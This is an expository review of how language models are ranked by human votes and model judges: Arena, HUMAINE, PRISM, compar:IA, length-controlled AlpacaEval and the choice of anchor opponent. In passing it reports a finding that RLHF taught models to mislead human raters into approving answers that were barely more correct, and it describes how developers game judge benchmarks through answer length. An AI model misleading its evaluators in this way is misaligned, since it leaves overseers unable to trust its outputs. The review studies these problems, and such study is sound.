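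In this test, the unchecked votes ranked the models correctly but understated the lead, as one would expect when the better model is also the more accurate one. The order could reverse if the less accurate model sounded more convincing. RLHF may make this more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made people approve of answers more often while barely making the answers more correct. On subjects that voters can't check, a win rate may therefore carry over to other people who can't check either, but it is poor evidence of what an expert would choose.

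Some prompts have no correct answer to check. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, on which 94% of the answers avoided taking a side. In the 81 decisive votes where one of the two answers took a side, that answer won 54% of the time, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%. Eighty-one votes are too few to show whether people like answers that take a side. Any preference would presumably also depend on whether the voter agreed with the side taken.

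### A small set of rankings

If no single ranking suits every subject, one remedy is to publish several. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose categories, weight them and see the models re-ranked. Users have to judge for themselves whether a category has enough votes to be reliable. One of the ten practitioners who tried the tool dismissed a 100% win rate for a model called Kimi in mathematics teaching because it was based on so few votes.

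Moondra and colleagues looked for a small set of rankings that would suit nearly everyone. They divided the same Arena data by language, language family, Arena's ten task labels and combinations of these, then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to every group with at least 50 votes. Including the global ranking, this gave 389 candidate rankings.

A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. A simple algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings chosen this way covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. At the 65% threshold, the five came from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge.

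Moondra and colleagues conclude that most users fall into one of five clusters of preference. The coverage figures can't support this, because a vote counts as covered if it fits any of the five rankings, and the ranking is chosen after the vote is known. Any ranking with wide gaps between its scores, paired with its reverse, would cover every vote even if people had voted at random, because one of the two would always put the winner far ahead.

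Small groups produce the wide gaps that make this easy. In a group of 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears about twice on average, and a model that happens to win both times gets an extreme score. The researchers also scored the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to. A fair test would choose a ranking for each user in advance, based on the language and subject of the prompt, and then use it to predict votes not used in the fitting.

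Two other figures in the paper make the global ranking look worse than it is. The first is that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets each one. If voters split 64 to 36 between two models, 72% of their votes cancel, yet a 64% win rate is a lead of 100 points on Arena's scale. The second is the claim that no model in the top 50 beats another more than 53% of the time. The paper's own list gives the first model a score of 1144 and the 50th a score of 876, which implies that the first would win about 82% of the time.

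The results for task labels are more reliable because those groups are large. Rankings fitted only to votes with one label, such as code or creative writing, matched those votes hardly any better than the global ranking did. Such broad labels may hide most of the differences between subjects. For example, "code" includes web design and data processing, and Jung and colleagues found that the rankings for both differ from the overall ranking.

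Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, avoid choosing models in hindsight by looking for a lottery, a list of models with a probability for each, and judging it by its win rate in the group where it does worst. Each user gets a model drawn at random from the lottery, so nobody needs to know which group a vote came from. When they split Arena votes into four groups by language, the best lottery for the pooled votes always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lottery with the highest win rate in its worst group mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because its opponent could be the same lottery. The method protects only the groups that the analyst separates, so a split by language doesn't protect users who ask about a subject on which one of the four models is weak.

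### A leaderboard for each prompt

Ranking models directly on a rare subject takes a very long time. Frick and colleagues estimate that Arena would need around a million votes in total to collect enough on SQL to rank models on it. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, instead uses votes on other prompts to predict how models would rank on a given prompt.

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" starts with a small language model and replaces the layer that produces text with one that produces a score for each of 130 models. The network takes only the prompt as input, not the models' answers. Training on up to 1.5 million Arena votes adjusts the scores for each prompt to predict which model won. The predictions use the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on the prompt. Votes on similar questions about databases or code can inform the scores for a question about SQL, so that question doesn't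 need thousands of votes of its own.

The method can rank models for a company without new votes. It predicts the outcome of every pairing of models on each of the company's prompts, then fits one set of scores to the predictions. Frick and colleagues tested it on two categories, Chinese and mathematics, by comparing the predicted win rates with those calculated from real votes. With 100 to 250 prompts, the predictions were about as close as sampling error in the votes would allow. Both categories are common on Arena, so the test doesn't show that the method works as well on subjects with few training votes.

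The evidence for Prompt-to-Leaderboard is better than the evidence for the five rankings, because Frick and colleagues tested it on votes they had held back. On 41,507 comparisons between 34 models, the overall leaderboard predicted the votes somewhat better than a coin toss. Prompt-to-Leaderboard's improvement over the leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. Knowing the prompt therefore helps a lot in predicting which model a voter will prefer, and an overall ranking leaves that information out.

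They also used the predictions to build a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four versions on Arena as if they were ordinary models and collected 8,616 votes. The best version scored 1389, 25 points above Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model it could choose from. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. When the router's score in its worst category is compared with Gemini's score in its own worst category, the lead grows to 51 points, or about 57%.

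All four versions beat Gemini-exp-1206, so the gain is probably real, but 25 points is likely an overestimate. The best version was the second smallest, and Frick and colleagues thought its score was partly luck because larger versions otherwise did better. The gain is also modest given how much better the method predicts votes. This may be partly because the strongest single model is already a good choice for many prompts, so the router can only improve on the rest.

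The hardest test used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions whose answers a computer can mark, so both the prompts and the standard of judgement were new. The largest router scored 59.3, barely above the 59.2 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best single model available to it. The router that had done best on Arena scored 58.4.

But someone using only Arena's overall list would not have known to choose Claude. ChatGPT-4o, which Frick and colleagues name among the site's top models at the time, scored 49.4 on LiveBench. The router, trained only on votes, scored about 10 points higher. Votes on the right kind of prompt can apparently be a fairly good guide to correctness even when the overall ranking is not. This worked on questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where Arena's voters have some chance of noticing a mistake. For a hospital's prompts, the method would predict which answers Arena's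 visitors would like, but the hospital's doctors might choose differently.

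## Evaluators of different ages, countries and dates

OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT labellers came from the same suppliers as the first, and Arena does not ask its voters who they are. Neither source can show whether a win rate would hold among people over 54, for example. To test that, researchers need to know their evaluators' ages, countries and backgrounds.

### A panel of known composition

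Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK for HUMAINE, the evaluation described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies and so gains if developers decide they need panels like this one. The authors have released the data, so others can check the results.

They recruited people from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. People who belonged to several groups could take part once for each.

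Participants chose a topic and typed each message once, and the site sent it to two anonymous models out of 28. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six, far more than in Arena's early data. A small OpenAI model flagged lazy or repetitive messages, and participants with three warnings (under 1.6%) had to leave the study. Sending both models the same messages keeps the comparison even, but a follow-up question that suits one model's answer may make little sense after the other's.

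Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five criteria: the task and its reasoning; communication style; adapting to the conversation; trust, ethics and safety; and overall performance.

### From votes to census-weighted scores

Petrova and colleagues turned the votes into scores with an extended Bradley–Terry model. For each question, every language model has a global score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given rater, model A's advantage over model B is

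η = (A's global score − B's) + (A's adjustments for the rater's groups − B's) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three adjustments on the same scale as one. The chances of the three possible votes are

Pr(A) = e^η / Z, Pr(tie) = ν / Z, Pr(B) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.22, two equal models tie 10% of the time. If A has a global lead of 0.2, it wins 54% of comparisons and B wins 36%. If the adjustments for older raters then move η by 0.3 in B's favour, B wins among those raters by 50% to 41%.

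The model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much the adjustments vary by age, by ethnicity and by politics. It uses those estimates to pull weakly supported adjustments towards zero, so a group with few votes gets a ranking close to everyone else's unless its votes are very different.

The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares of the population. If half of a panel is under 35 but only 30% of the population is, post-stratification reduces that group's weight from 50% to 30%.

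| | Share of panel | Share of population | Prefer model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 35 and over | 50% | 70% | 40% |

On the panel, A's win rate is 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 40% = 52.5%. With the population's weights, it is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5%, so B is ahead. HUMAINE applies census weights to the group adjustments instead of the win rates, but the principle is the same.

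Post-stratification corrects the share of older people in a panel, but it doesn't correct for differences between older people who join panels and those who don't. Those who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. If 50% of all people aged 35 and over preferred A, instead of the 40% found in the panel, A's true win rate would be 54.5%, and reweighting would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

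The method also treats age, ethnicity and politics as separate effects that add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates in combinations of groups. In the UK, one combination of ethnicity and politics differed from the additive prediction by 8.5 percentage points, but some of these combinations had very little data. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26 comparisons. Tie rates also don't show which model people prefer, so the check provides little evidence about whether the rankings would change.

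### Rankings by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 was second. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, and two versions of xAI's Grok came next, and the intervals around their scores overlapped closely.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Randomly reordering 28 models would move each by about nine places on average. A shift of 2.8 places corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.9, so the age groups' rankings were still very similar.

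Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people under 35, but fifth and tenth among those over 54. Gemini did better with older people, ranking first in the older age groups in both countries. It was also the best single choice for the pooled Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, so its lead held with a very different set of voters and prompts. However, it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks.

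The rankings also changed with the question. Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for communication style, while Magistral came second for adapting to the conversation and 12th for trust, ethics and safety. Gemini came first on all five questions in the paper's results, although the paper's discussion names DeepSeek V3 as the leader on communication.

Magistral's 12th place on trust is weak evidence, because people chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, compared with 10% on the overall question. Ties pull win rates towards 50%. If 60% of the people with a preference chose model A, its win rate would be 59% on the overall question but only 53.5% on trust. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little basis for judging. The second explanation is plausible, since over 70% of the conversations were requests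 for information, many of them about health, sport, technology or cooking. A model's safety would matter more in a test with prompts that could elicit bad behaviour.

Older people also chose ties slightly more often on the overall question, with 12.5% among those over 54 and 9.7% among those under 35.

### Taste, topic or chance

Petrova and colleagues conclude that age is the main source of disagreement among the three characteristics they studied, and that a single leaderboard does not show it. But sampling error also changes ranks. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. A win rate from one group alone would therefore have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, enough to move a model several places when win rates are close. The hierarchical statistical model reduces this error but does not remove it.

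Chance alone is unlikely to fully explain why ranks shifted by 2.8 places for the age groups but only 1.3 or 1.5 for the political and ethnic groups. The groups were about the same size, so sampling error should have moved their ranks by similar amounts. Some of the difference could still be noise, because the statistical model shrinks adjustments less where it finds more variation and so would remove less noise from the age results.

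Single examples are less reliable. Magistral was close to its rivals, and Petrova and colleagues presumably chose it from the 28 models because its drop in rank was striking. The drop from first to fifth in the US could be mostly noise, though the drop from second to tenth in the UK is harder to dismiss.

Participants' choice of topics is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time on technology and 40% of the time on health, whoever is judging. If 70% of younger people's questions are about technology and 30% are about health, and older people's proportions are reversed, A wins 54% of comparisons among the young and 46% among the old. The two groups would rank the models differently despite having identical tastes.

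People of different ages ask about different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, also recruited through Prolific. (Its lead author, Hannah Rose Kirk, is not the Kirk who led the comparison of RLHF with SFT.) Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones. Overall, 11% of the links tested between a personal characteristic and a topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

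The ranking of the 21 models in PRISM also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could choose any topic, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues warn that differences between groups' favourite models may therefore come from what each group asks.

Taste also matters, since people who asked the same thing still disagreed, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. This shows that individuals differ on the same prompt, but doesn't establish that older people differ from younger people.

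HUMAINE's data could help separate the two explanations. Petrova and colleagues had a language model label every conversation by subject and task, but their ranking model includes neither label, and they don't compare age groups within a subject. If Magistral still ranked lower among older people than younger people when both asked about health, topic choice would be a much weaker explanation.

The cause of the difference between age groups hardly matters to a company whose older customers can ask whatever they like, because a ranking from older participants reflects both their tastes and their questions. But if topics caused the difference, the ranking by age would be of little use for a product that fixes the prompts, such as a tool for filling in tax returns.

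### Other countries

HUMAINE covers only the US and UK. In PRISM, ranks varied more widely between regions. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues balanced the types of conversation, so regional differences in the share of controversial topics probably don't explain these shifts.

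Chance may explain much of it. The UK and US samples made up about 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving roughly 900 for the rest of the world. When the team repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, preferences were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, and a regional group of similar size would be about as unreliable.

PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's, with OpenAI's GPT models doing much worse in PRISM and Zephyr-7B doing much better. PRISM's evaluators were more varied, but its conversations were also more controversial and its models were instructed to keep answers under 50 words, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

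A national voting site can collect far more votes from one country. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's equivalent of Arena, which opened in October 2024. By February 2026 the site had collected over 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. It has published a Bradley–Terry leaderboard since November 2025 and updates it weekly.

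The site requires no account and collects no information about age, education or occupation, which makes it easy to use but rules out post-stratification. Its users are unlikely to be typical of France. Termignon and colleagues say that the users tend to be people already interested in AI, and that schools and universities use the site heavily. Science, technology and education together account for 32% of prompts. Visitors know that the government may publish what they type, so they have reason to avoid entering confidential work.

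Voters on compar:IA could soon be younger. PIX, an online service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. If one in ten cast a single vote, they would add 150,000 votes to the existing 250,000. The ranking could then shift because the voters were younger, and nobody could correct for this without knowing their ages.

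### Stricter voters

The same group of evaluators can also change its standards over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, tests this with Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers kept only models whose versions were fixed, such as dated releases of GPT-4 and models with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

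They then measured how the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair changed over time. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Stronger opponents can't explain the rise directly, because each comparison over time involves the same two models. But voters could have been reacting to better models they had seen elsewhere on the site. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore checked whether voters became harsher just after seeing a strong model that Arena had chosen for them, and found no such effect. They tested other explanations by restricting which votes they analyzed or adding statistical controls.

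| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Control for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Models with stable answer lengths only | 1.16 |
| Changes to the site | Compare votes only within periods between page updates | 1.03 |
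| Different voters | Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every test, though it was noticeably smaller in some. The within-voter results are the strongest evidence that people became stricter, because a change in who visited the site could not produce them. However, each "voter" is a network address, which several people may share.

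Harder prompts remain the most serious alternative explanation. Regular visitors may have learned to ask questions that expose a model's weaknesses, and the researchers had only rough difficulty tags to check this because the data contain no text. A test on frequently repeated prompts gave a similar rise of 1.61 points, but with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Newcomers provide better evidence against this explanation. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote, before they could have learned anything from voting on the site, though they may have learned to ask harder questions elsewhere.

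Voters could have raised their standards, or they could have begun to read more carefully and notice more mistakes. Either change would make an old model look worse, and the votes can't distinguish between them. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, but the overall share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in both months, at 20.6% and 19.4%.

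The order of the models was much steadier. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend between January and August 2024, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. But in the 2023 data, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes. The 2024 average could also hide opposite changes in different pairs of models.

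Stricter voters can change a published win rate even if their preferences between models stay the same. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner, and the site counts every other vote as half a win. If 64% of votes have a winner, its win rate is 60.7%. If more "both are bad" votes reduce that share to 50%, its win rate falls to 58.3%, and its lead on Arena's scale shrinks from about 75 points to 58. Leaving out those votes would avoid this effect.

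For absolute ratings, the three researchers propose using old models as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could use the same method to tell whether users' complaints reflect a worse product or higher expectations.

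### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences recorded in 2023 still predicted people's choices in September 2025. They brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries. By then, 32% of them used language models every day, up from 5%.

The team had trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 2023 ratings. One used everyone's ratings together, while the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Participants compared both with the original Llama and with a version whose instructions contained personal information about the participant. They chose a favourite from the four models' first answers without knowing which model had written which.

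| Model | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal profiles | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Personal information in the instructions | 17.7% |

The model trained on pooled ratings had 1.31 times the original's odds of being the favourite, or about a 57% chance of winning a direct choice between them. Its advantage did not differ significantly in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM participants had not been asked to discuss. This is good evidence that a modest preference can last two years and carry over to a new subject, at least among the people who supplied the training data. Part of the advantage came from longer answers, which participants tended to favour.

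Participants' descriptions of what they wanted from AI also changed little. When Kirk, Leqi and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Showing people their own words probably encourages agreement, but only 47% chose to edit the statements, and most of the edits were small. This is compatible with the stricter voting on Arena, since people can want the same qualities but expect more of each.

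### Inconsistent raters

Some of the variation between evaluators also occurs within a single person. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked the four models and also rated them from 0 to 100 after the same conversations. Their highest-rated model was their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

If inconsistent raters vote at random, they pull win rates towards 50% without changing the winner. For example, if 70% of careful voters prefer model A and a fifth of all votes are random, A's win rate is 66%. The winner can change only if the inconsistent raters favour the other model.

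In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These are ratings of harm, so the figure doesn't mean that 18.6% of win rates would reverse.

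The result also depends on a debatable measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that person rated. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for methods would look inconsistent, though the distinction is sensible. Dropping such people could remove the most attentive raters and leave those who treat a whole theme as dangerous.

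Repeated ratings by the same person give clearer evidence. One PRISM participant saw the same standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. This fits Jung and colleagues' suspicion that many Arena votes on greetings are arbitrary. It is unclear how common such cases are, because Ghafouri and colleagues class 20% of similar pairs in PRISM as inconsistent in their main table but 55% in their appendix, at the same similarity threshold. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, since PRISM showed several answers side by side and a dull reply looks better next to a bad one.

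PluriHarms found that age, politics and the other characteristics it examined explained almost none of the inconsistency in raters' answers. Weighting raters to match the census would therefore not remove the inconsistency, and a developer would have to ask some raters the same question twice to find the unreliable ones.

### A ranking that represents minorities

A single ranking can be a poor guide for some evaluators, even if the panel is representative and its members are perfectly consistent. In PRISM's US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others chosen at random.

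*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models, *a* to *f*, in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. Each model therefore beats every later one by 60% to 40%, and a Bradley–Terry ranking puts *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. A user who tries only these three will be happy if they are in the majority, but a user in the minority will have tried only their three least favourite models.

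The win rates alone aren't enough to detect this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with exactly the same win rate for every pair, but in which everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, so the same top three would suit it well. To distinguish the two populations, a site needs data on how the same person judges several different pairs.

Their proposed standard, local stability, applies to the top *k* models for every *k*. A list of *k* models fails if more than 1/*k* of users prefer some model outside it to every model on it. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them. Replacing *c* with *f* would fix this, since every user's favourite would then be on the list.

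Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users based on Arena data. They created 20 groups of users, each centred on the ranking of the top 20 models in one category of prompts. When users within a group were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with high variation it always passed. The two new methods passed every time.

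The simulation shows that the problem could arise with realistic differences between rankings, but its groups represent kinds of prompts rather than kinds of people. It also gives each simulated user only one ranking, whereas a real person may prefer one model for code and another for letters.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. For a single list of *k* models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/*k*, which is no limit for lists of 16 or fewer. The guarantee for a full ranking is weaker still. The main practical obstacle is collecting the data, because the methods need many comparisons from each user, with each pair chosen based on earlier answers. Arena's early users cast only a few votes each on average. A paid panel could supply those comparisons more easily than a public website.

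## Model judges, answer length and the choice of opponent

Developers can't recruit a panel of thousands each time they change a model, so to test it they usually have a language model choose between answers. One of the best-known such tests is AlpacaEval, whose 805 prompts served as unfamiliar instructions in the comparison of RLHF with SFT. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. It compares its own answer to each prompt with the new model's and gives the probability that the new model's is better.

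AlpacaEval's developers built it to guide work on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers, as the judge did. The lack of a length correction became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because model developers could raise their rank by making their models write more.

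Dubois and colleagues tested how much answer length could raise win rates by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail, a difference of 313 points on Arena's scale. Asking for detail also raised the win rate of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that a version of GPT-4 scored without that request.

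### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. It uses logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome from several factors. For model m, opponent b and prompt x, the equation is

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second, ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the opponent's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. Tanh levels off at 1, so adding more text to an already long answer has little effect. The third term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the opponent (γ_x) and how much that difficulty affects each model (ψ).

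The researchers first fit a regression to all the models on the leaderboard to estimate γ for each prompt. They then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, predict each model's chance of winning on each prompt, and average that model's predictions.

For example, suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the prompt term is 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The log-odds of the model winning are then 0.36, a 59% chance. Without the length term they are −0.4, a 40% chance, so the model is favored on this prompt only because its answer is longer.

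The correction reversed the order of some real models. Before it, a version of Mistral from the company Snorkel had a higher win rate than Claude 3 Opus, 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from learning to write at length.

The correction also made it harder to raise a score by asking for detail, though much more so for GPT-4 Turbo than for the other models:

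| Model | Win rate | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

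On Arena's scale, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 313 points to 68, but the older GPT-4's range shrank only from 186 to 107. The remaining difference may partly reflect quality, since asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the increase is 0.07, so it could be partly chance. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. In Li and colleagues' test of 20 models, the length-controlled version reached only 0.92.

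Developers can still exploit the correction. If they cut their model's worst answers to a few characters, the regression attributes the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which lowered the corrected figure to 12.2%.

### Style control and the objection to it

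LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the human votes on Arena by adding length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry regression. It divided each difference between two answers by their total, (A − B)/(A + B), because 20 extra tokens matter more to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If the team scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of comparisons between otherwise equal models. Adjusting for style lowered xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

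Voters elsewhere also tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by registered users of the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. But the effects of style can depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently in web search and went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores for that leaderboard.

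The main objection to these adjustments is that length can be part of quality. Explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. LMSYS gives this example and acknowledges that its regression can't separate the two effects. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what judges reward into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which depends on length. In its experiments, length affected win rates through the amount of information. If readers want that information, removing the effect of length makes the better answer look worse than it is.

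Tone raises the same difficulty. On Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and extending style control to emoji and tone lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to "roast" them and so wanted a negative tone.

The raw win rate better predicts what similar people will choose when they see the answers as written. The adjusted win rate is more useful to someone who doesn't care about length or will limit it anyway, but it is an estimate for different answers that nobody has compared. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to test the effects of style directly.

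Another approach is to measure substance separately. Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of factual accuracy, because voters may not notice false claims. Model judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every model with a single opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of opponent. They used 22 models' answers to 750 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, 250 of them for creative writing.

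To build a reference ranking, the researchers had a judge compare the answers of all 231 possible pairs of models on every prompt, which took 173,250 comparisons, and then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They call this ranking "quadratic" because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models. They then made 22 more rankings, each using a different model as the only opponent.

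They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Only opponent | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with Arena's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
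| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

With Gemma, a mid-ranked model, as the opponent, 5 of the 231 model pairs came out in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. With o3, the strongest model, 21 did. Using weak opponents such as Llama 4 Maverick also gave rankings that matched the all-pairs ranking poorly.

A very strong opponent shrinks the differences between models' win rates because it usually beats good and mediocre models alike. Suppose model A is 100 points stronger than model B on Arena's scale. Against an opponent halfway between them, A wins 57% of comparisons and B wins 43%. Against an opponent 400 points above that midpoint, A wins 12% and B wins 7%, so the difference falls from 14 percentage points to 5. A very weak opponent has the same effect because both models nearly always beat it.

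In the study, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the models' results against the opponent differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3-mini, the best choice by this measure. If one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, detecting this reliably takes 617 of them. The test would therefore need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the opponent or 1,010 with o3-mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

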